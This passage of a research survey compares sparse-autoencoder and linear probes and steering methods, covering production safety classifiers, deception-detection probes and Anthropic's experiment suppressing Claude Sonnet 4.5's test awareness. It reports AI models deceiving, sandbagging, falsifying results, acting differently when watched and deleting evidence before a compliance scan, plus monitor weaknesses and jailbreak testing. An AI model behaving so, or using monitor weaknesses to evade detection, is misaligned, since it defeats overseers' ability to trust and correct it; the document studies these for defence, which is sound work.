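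Two features of the study put SAEs at a disadvantage. First, the researchers removed cues that SAE probes could have used. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the researchers noticed because a latent for question marks separated the two groups so well. They removed this cue and other formatting differences, though these had probably helped the linear probe too. Second, the linear probe's score was so close to perfect that SAE probes could at best have tied with it. Harder tasks would have left more room for SAE probes to score higher than the linear probe.

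### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on 113 datasets, including difficult ones such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement followed logically from another. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

They measured how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to existing methods. The existing methods were logistic regression (the linear probe above) and four others, including small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. Then they repeated this with SAE probes of 16 or 128 latents among the candidates. Suppose an SAE probe beats logistic regression by 0.91 to 0.90 on the validation set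 but loses by 0.87 to 0.89 on the test set. Adding SAE probes then lowers the recorded test score by 0.02. Choosing the method by test score would have hidden this loss.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions in which they expected SAEs to help:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
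- **Class imbalance:** positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Distribution shift:** on eight datasets, the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

In the last two conditions, the validation data represented the test data poorly, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse under distribution shift.

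A latent's description can mislead. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had read only the description would have expected it to work in both languages.

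Several apparent successes of SAEs also disappeared when they were compared with stronger baselines. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. It led the researchers to notice a spurious cue, as the AI text more often ended with a full stop and the human text with a space. They later ran the ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, contradicting their initial view that only an SAE could have revealed the cue.

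The SAE kept some advantage over logistic regression in detecting wrong labels. A latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and often seemed to be right. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also identified many of the mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, even though the two methods were about equally accurate overall.

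The third case involved information spread over a whole text. The first experiments used only the activation at the last token. When the researchers took each latent's highest value across the text, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the baseline access to the whole text, using an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a good baseline. They also say that spotting problems in datasets was considerably easier in practice with SAEs, because tools for browsing latents already existed.

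### What the comparison leaves open

A reader of that post objected that the main experiments used the same layer for every task. That layer was the best on average for the baselines, but a model might represent a particular concept more cleanly at another layer. An ordinary linear probe can compensate by combining many weakly related directions, but a sparse probe cannot. Someone replied that this did favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

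Synthetic data offer a partial answer, because researchers build the activations from known directions and don't have to choose a layer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on such data, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The gap therefore cannot come only from testing at the wrong layer. Newer SAE designs have not closed the gap on real models either. An SAE introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on a standard SAE benchmark, but improved on them only marginally on Kantamneni's 113 datasets.

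Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raises the more basic objection that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He thinks these experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He would prefer a test in which people read descriptions of the latents and decide which latents a classifier may use.

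Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this on three of their OOD tasks, with a language model in place of the person. The model ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, this raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen between familiar and unfamiliar data. Marks's argument still limits what the results can show about SAEs as a tool for discovery, but the comparison is directly relevant to a developer who has labels and wants a classifier, and it favours the linear probe.

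### Where SAE probes have done better

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial system. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, deployed it with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Nguyen et al., 2025) describes classifiers meant to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

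The researchers ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and classified each token from its activation at layer 12. The SAE probe found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including extensively tuned attention probes. The SAE probe also did better when some of the training labels were corrupted. The main exception was English-only data, where SAE probes had no advantage. The researchers compared languages on synthetic data, using different SAEs for different languages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage on real messages came from Japanese.

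Goodfire tried several classifiers for these probes and used the best for each input. The best were ensembles of decision trees, not the simple linear probes described above. Decision trees usually split on one number at a time, which may suit latents better than raw activations, because a single number in a raw activation rarely has a clear meaning.

Goodfire suggests other reasons why its results differ from earlier ones, including a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller SAE dictionary and the need to classify individual tokens. However, a simpler option, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire recommends probes mainly to companies that expect to add new categories, because probes let them do so without retraining the detector.

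Both kinds of probe had a clearer advantage in cost. They cost between 10 and 500 times less to run than large language models that performed comparably when prompted to do the same job. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51% when prompted to find the personal information, whereas the SAE probe on its activations reached 96%.

A different reason to use SAEs, given in several studies from 2026, is that people can inspect what the classifier relies on. *SAE-Audit* (2026) reports that probes on latents were as accurate as the alternatives in predictions about clinical trials. Individual latents detected 58 expert-annotated attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for a random dictionary and 5 for neurons. However, in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of monitoring how AI agents use tools, linear probes on raw activations beat SAE probes on every reported measure for two models. The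 researchers still kept the SAE probes to see which latents were involved.

An SAE may also explain only part of what an existing probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a published probe for code that cheats by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing the latents most closely aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations, but almost none of its predictions on the original activations. Anyone using latents to explain a linear probe should first check how much of the probe's signal the reconstruction preserves.

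A different complex method, sparse coding, may be useful. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested it on toy data with more concepts than dimensions. In training, the first concept occurred with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third never occurred together. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on the missing combination, but sparse coding succeeded. It searches separately for the few directions that best rebuild each activation, instead of using a fixed encoder. This is slower, and success on a toy problem does not show that the method would work on a large model.

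### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published reports in January 2026 on probes designed for their own products, and neither used SAEs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have another language model read every prompt, which can double the cost of running the system, whereas a probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed.

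The simplest probe in the study applied a linear function to each token's activation and averaged the resulting scores. This worked badly on long prompts. If 50 of a prompt's 900,000 tokens are harmful and score 10, while the rest score −1, the average is still about −1, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. A better approach is to average the scores over short windows and use the highest average. The team's preferred probe passed each activation through a small neural network, used attention to compute a weighted average score for each ten-token window, and took the highest one.

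The table compares some of the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the prompts. "Moving average" means a linear probe that takes the highest value of a running average. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that a language model rewrote to look like part of an innocent story.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
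|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |

The weighted error covers more tests than the table shows and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By this measure, averaging made the linear probe useless for long attacks. The moving average fixed that problem but raised far too many false alarms. The preferred probe avoided both problems without training on long prompts, which would have made training 22 times as expensive.

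Kramár and colleagues write that one probe outperformed all the language models, but in their own results Flash and Pro did slightly better than every probe. The probes were, however, more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. The researchers also combined a probe with Flash, sending Flash only the prompts on which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total. This gave a lower error than either alone at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the error bars were wide. They say that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but warn that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

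Anthropic built probes to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single linear probe trained on the activations from all of a model's layers. The probe updates its score as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Two changes to training made a large difference. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also gave more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, because otherwise the probe would learn to flag the harmless openings of conversations that later turned harmful.

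On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. That nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, though the probe flagged more innocent scientific questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes, and a weighted average of their scores worked better than either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which would normally make the combination look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

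The researchers estimate that a probe that reads all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, about 21,000 times as many. The final system therefore uses the probe to check every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier.

During a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system needed about 40 times less computation than a language-model classifier that read everything. It also needed about eight times less than an earlier two-stage system without a probe, though that system refused slightly fewer queries (0.036%). Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system and found one serious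 vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None found a method that drew out detailed answers to all eight target questions.

### Deception, labels and correlates

An expert can usually tell whether a request asks for help with an attack, but a model's deception is harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the reliably labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They also considered workarounds, which seemed useful but not sufficient on their own.

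One workaround is to train probes on deception that researchers have asked for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in situations where a model deceived without being told to, such as an insider trading scenario. They also found that linear probes did better than SAE probes.

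A probe that detects one kind of deception well may not be useful for detecting another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on false statements about information in the model's context, then applied them to models that falsely denied having a hidden goal. In one test the AUROC was 0.997, and the probes caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. On a model organism that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63.

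A probe can also have a high AUROC but a poor detection rate at the thresholds a monitor would need. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for AI agents that falsify their results. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. At the 2% rate, a monitor checking 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, would catch about 57 of them and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if a second classifier that uses more compute checks every alarm, as in Anthropic's system, but not if people have to read them all.

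Even an accurate probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception. The risk is greatest when the deceptive examples all come from prompts that ask for deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that one family of probes detected whether the model was working under deceptive instructions rather than whether it had deceived anyone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes on inserted answers that made no claim about the facts in question. There were no lies to detect, but the probes still distinguished honest from dishonest instructions.

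von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses, half of them true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model would normally say, even if it suited the character. Not everyone would call that lying, but a user who receives the false statement is misinformed either way.

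In the first version of the test, the true and false answers came with different instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instructions to play a character, many of the probes failed.

To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that scored the false answer as more truthful was probably detecting whether the answer followed instructions. In the second dataset, truth conflicted with the answer the model was most likely to give, and in the third, with the private beliefs of the character it was playing. Each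 of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

All eight were linear probes that differed mainly in their training data, so the researchers changed the data. They trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on examples in which a true answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than any earlier probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* likewise found that adding just four writing styles to the training data helped probes work on styles they had not seen. More varied data can fix some failures without a more complex method, provided someone suspects the misleading cue and can collect examples that separate it from the property. Von Klinski and colleagues knew which three cues they were testing, so their probe may still rely on a fourth that they did not test.

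## Changing what a model does

A developer who can detect a behaviour usually wants to change it too, for example to make a model flatter its users less. The standard tools are prompting and fine-tuning, neither of which requires looking inside the model. Interpretability researchers offer steering as an alternative.

### Computing a steering vector

The simplest recipe is called *difference in means*. Researchers collect one set of texts that shows the behaviour or topic and another that doesn't. They run the model on both sets, average the activations of each set at one layer, and subtract:

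$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ and $\bar{h}^{-}$ are the two averages, $h$ is an activation that the model computes later while answering a user, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour.

Suppose activations have three entries and a researcher wants a model to talk about the sea. Two texts about the sea produce the activations (3, 2, 0) and (1, 2, −2), which average to (2, 2, −1). Two texts about other things produce (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 2, 0), which average to (0, 1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (2, 1, −2). Dividing it by its length, 3, gives a vector of length 1, and a new activation of (1, 1, 1) has a projection of 0.33 onto that direction. Adding half the steering vector to the new activation gives (2, 1.5, 0) and raises the projection to 1.83, while subtracting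 half gives (0, 0.5, 2) and lowers it to −1.17.

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, but leaves any unintended difference in the vector. If both texts about the sea were also in the past tense, and the other texts were not, the vector would push the model towards the past tense as well. Researchers therefore try to write pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, and a single well-matched pair is sometimes enough.

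A linear probe also supplies a direction, but a direction that separates two groups well can be a poor choice for steering. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first entry of a two-entry activation, while sentence length shifts both entries by the same amount. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the effect of length, so a good probe will learn a direction like (1, −1). But the concept itself moves activations along (1, 0), and difference in means gives this direction if the two groups have the same average length. Steering with the probe's direction would also change the second entry, which the concept does not affect.

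An SAE offers thousands of ready-made directions, one for each latent. To steer with a latent, researchers use its decoder direction $d_f$, which is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. They can simply add a multiple of it, as they would with any steering vector. They can also *clamp* the latent, the method that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use in *Steering LLMs?*. They run the encoder, replace the latent's value $z_f$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, decode the result, and add back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, which leaves

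$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

If the latent's value is 2 and the researcher clamps it to 10, the activation moves by 8 times the decoder direction. Clamping the latent to zero removes its contribution, which changes the activation only at tokens where the latent is active, whereas subtracting a fixed steering vector changes the activation at every token.

With an SAE, the researcher doesn't have to write contrasting texts but still has to find the right latent, usually by searching the latents' descriptions. A description based on the text that activates a latent doesn't show what the model will write when the researcher turns that latent up.

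### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on a large scale. They intervened at two layers in each of the chat versions of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of the four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it.

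Each supervised method could learn from 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

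$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A model that repeats "bridge bridge bridge" therefore scores 0, even though its output includes the concept.

For detection, the methods had to classify passages by whether they contained the concept. Some passages were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense.

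The table gives averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | 88.8% | – |
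| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 (the researchers' own method) | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 45.8% | 0.712 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.105 | 43.1% | 0.652 |
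| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |
| Word counts | – | – | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to steer. Another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. Prompting's lead was small on the 2B model but large on the 9B one, where it scored about 1.07 at both layers and the best fine-tuning method scored less than 0.78. A larger model follows instructions better, but the other steering methods did not benefit comparably from its size. The full fine-tuning result is less certain than the others because the researchers were able to run it on only 20 concepts.

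The methods ranked quite differently on detection. Difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. SAE latents chosen by description did much worse than a classifier that only counted words. Choosing the latent with labelled data closed most of the gap, which suggests that many of the descriptions were wrong or that a better latent was available. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

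The supervised methods' detection scores may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier could score better by recognising each model's writing style. The difficult negative examples reduce this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

A method's performance at detection was largely unrelated to its performance at steering. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labelled data to pick SAE latents greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

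Prompting won easily in AxBench, which is often cited as a victory for simple methods. Among the methods that edit activations, however, the simplest, difference in means, did only a little better than the SAE, while ReFT-r1, which requires training, scored more than twice as high. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to make the model produce responses that contain it. Learning from the model's output seems to have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised steering vector also learned from output and came last. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the other learned directions at 1, but let this vector take any length because they found it hard to steer with at length 1.

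The benchmark also covers only part of what developers want from steering. All its tasks involve adding a harmless concept that the model will include when asked. It doesn't test whether steering can suppress a behaviour that persists despite instructions.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish *input features*, latents that mainly respond to particular words in the text, from *output features*, latents that mainly make the model more likely to write particular words. One input feature in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up further made the model write "school" repeatedly. An output feature promoted the word "hair", and at the right strength it made the model write an intelligible sentence about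 a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues developed a quick test to find output features. They first multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's final weight matrix, which shows the 20 words or word fragments that the latent should promote. Then they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. The latent's *output score* is approximately

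$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the token is near the top of the ranking, the score is almost equal to its probability. The test takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled data.

Latents in the first half of the network mostly had output scores near zero, and high scores were common only in the last third. Few latents scored highly as both input and output features, so a researcher who picks a latent because it reliably activates on the right words will often pick one that is bad for steering.

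On AxBench's tasks for the 9B model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these results:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, replication without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's figures. But much of that gain came before they applied the filter, since their replication already scored higher than AxBench had, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model's ratings were unstable. The filter itself multiplied their unfiltered score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

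The filtered averages also appear to include only the concepts whose latents passed the test, while the other methods were scored on all 500. A developer who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the filter removed its latent. The output score is still useful to anyone who has already decided to steer with an SAE, because it takes little compute and helps them avoid latents that won't work.

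Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. With latents chosen this way, SAEs came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, but prompting still did better.

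They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. They say that AxBench instead used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept. The choice of latents and concepts probably explains more of the difference between the results. Keeping the 50 best matches selects concepts that the SAE represents well, while LoRA's score comes from a different list that nobody had selected in its favour.

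Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a slightly unfair baseline, because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how well SAEs represent concepts, but that training is a reason to use a prompt if someone just wants a model to mention baseball.

Their procedure also needs labels, so it loses the SAE's main attraction, which was working without them. Someone with a set of tagged posts could use them to compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also tries to improve the choice of latents, and it uses a simple method, a linear probe, to do so. It reports that choosing latents only by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour works poorly, and that latents whose directions resemble the probe's tend to steer about as well as the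 top-ranked ones. It therefore proposes adding these neighbours to the selection.

### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests

Prompting is less helpful for suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because a suspicious model has little reason to believe a prompt that says the situation is real. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to suppress this suspicion by steering.

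The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it can delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of the scenarios that the situation looked like a test. The scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, which may have made them easier to recognise.

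The researchers then tried 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." The other ten were SAE latents with descriptions such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token.

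Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though most caused misbehaviour in 1–5% or none. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by less and never caused misbehaviour, so damaging the model's activations is not enough to produce the effect.

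Google DeepMind's team says the experiment revealed that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned about 8% of the time. That matches Anthropic's figure, but the figure is the highest of 14 results on one set of scenarios, and it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Even if it were the only result, 8 cases out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 15% on such scenarios. The effect also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent. On a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero, although Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned being tested in only 10% of those scenarios before the intervention.

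The team also says that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. In its discussion, Anthropic gives the 8–9% maximum without saying which kind of direction produced it. In a second experiment, another model held long conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic singles out two directions, one of each kind, that increased several sorts of misbehaviour. One was the difference between the fictional and real prompts, and the other was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content.

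The comparison also wasn't controlled, since the researchers gave all the SAE directions the same length but let the lengths of the prompt-based ones vary, and they adjusted the strengths by trial and error. Still, DeepMind's team had expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one, and in this experiment using a pair of sentences worked at least as well.

The SAE did help to reveal the problem. Before trying to steer the model, Anthropic's researchers compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one, looking for latents that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Several of the ten latents that had increased most were related to fake or fictional content. The researchers concentrated on the model's awareness of being tested because of this finding and because the model increasingly mentioned it.

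### Whether the vector causes the misbehaviour itself

A steering vector might make a model misbehave without showing how it would normally act. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents awareness of being tested and (0, 1) represents ethical behaviour. If a researcher's vector for test awareness is actually a mixture of the two, (0.5, 0.5), subtracting 2 times this vector lowers both by 1. The model then misbehaves because the researcher has weakened its ethics, even though it might never have misbehaved in a real situation.

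Anthropic raises this possibility and can't rule it out, but considers it unlikely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the latents don't appear to represent ethics. Google DeepMind's team also doubts that it happened here, but considers it important to check. The random latents don't settle the question, because a random direction is unlikely to contain much of the ethics direction.

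The financial crimes test offers a little evidence against this explanation. If the vectors simply made the model less ethical, they should have caused some misbehaviour there too, but they caused none. That test may have been less tempting, though. A stronger check would apply the same vectors where the model already believes the situation is real. The vectors would have no awareness of testing to suppress, so any increase in misbehaviour would have to come from something else in them.

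Researchers can also study models whose true behaviour is known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms (models deliberately given a known trait) to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can steer such a model during an evaluation and see whether it behaves as it does outside one. If it does something it was not trained to do in either setting, the steering vector is probably the cause.

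The misbehaviour may also have less dramatic explanations. In the scenario about leaked techniques, the steered model deleted the files without any visible reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available, or may simply have made it reason less well. In the long conversations, the model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions, and the researchers found no sign that it was pursuing hidden aims.

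In the same scenario, the unsteered model had refused to delete the files and hadn't mentioned a test. Steering against awareness of tests still changed what it did, which suggests that this awareness can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't express it. The researchers also checked whether the latents predicted behaviour without steering, using an earlier version of the model that misbehaved more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the latents distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. Awareness of tests therefore seems to explain only a small part of why the model behaved well in one scenario and badly in another.

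### Removing knowledge

Developers may want to remove an ability from a model entirely, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers call this *unlearning*. It is harder to evaluate than steering a model towards a topic, because the model has to fail on dangerous questions while still answering harmless ones on closely related subjects.

SAEs looked promising for unlearning because, if one latent represented a dangerous subject, researchers could clamp it to zero or a negative value and leave everything else alone. Farrell, Lau and Conmy explored the idea in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). Google DeepMind's team later listed unlearning among the tasks on which SAEs had given poor results. Work on the idea has continued. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends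 a version that clamps latents only under certain conditions, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also intervenes while the model runs.

However good the SAE is, clamping changes only the activations and not the weights, so the knowledge is still in the model. That may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where users can't switch the clamping off, but clamping offers no protection once the weights are public. A latent that detects a subject may also be active on all text about that subject, so clamping it could interfere with a student's question about how vaccines work as well as with a dangerous one.

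### Where editing activations has an advantage

Wu and colleagues acknowledge an earlier result that conflicts with theirs. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from using regular expressions (compact codes for matching patterns in text) in the programs it wrote. Their method was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method they tested did better on one measure without doing worse on another.

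A developer could instead tell the model not to use regular expressions, but models sometimes do not follow such instructions. The developer could also check each line of code automatically and make the model rewrite any line that contains a regular expression. By then, however, the model may already have planned the program around it, for instance by leaving out variables that another solution would need.

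*Sam Marks's Shortform* gives two reasons why the SAE did well. First, training a good probe is difficult because it is hard to collect examples that isolate the use of regular expressions from everything else in a program. Second, steering with SAE latents had fewer side effects than the alternatives. This may be partly because clamping a latent to zero has no effect when the latent is inactive.

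Marks is less sure that the advantage would last. He expects interpretability to be most useful where something fundamental prevents researchers from collecting good labelled data, and he thinks data on regular expressions are merely annoying to collect. He tentatively guesses that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train probes that outperform the SAE. He still counts the result in the SAE's favour, because most developers don't have that skill or won't spend the time.

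In the fine-tuning project by Casademunt and Juang, the obstacle was part of the task, since they could not remove the misleading cue from the training data. They first tried several methods that failed, including one that removed unwanted concept directions from the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight. In the method that worked, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), they removed the directions from the activations during fine-tuning. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the operation is

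$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

In the earlier example, removing the direction for the sea turns the activation (2, 1.5, 0) into about (0.78, 0.89, 1.22), whose projection onto that direction is zero. The later layers can no longer use the direction to tell whether the text is about the sea, so learning to depend on it would not lower the training loss. To remove several concepts, researchers remove every direction in the space that the concepts' directions span.

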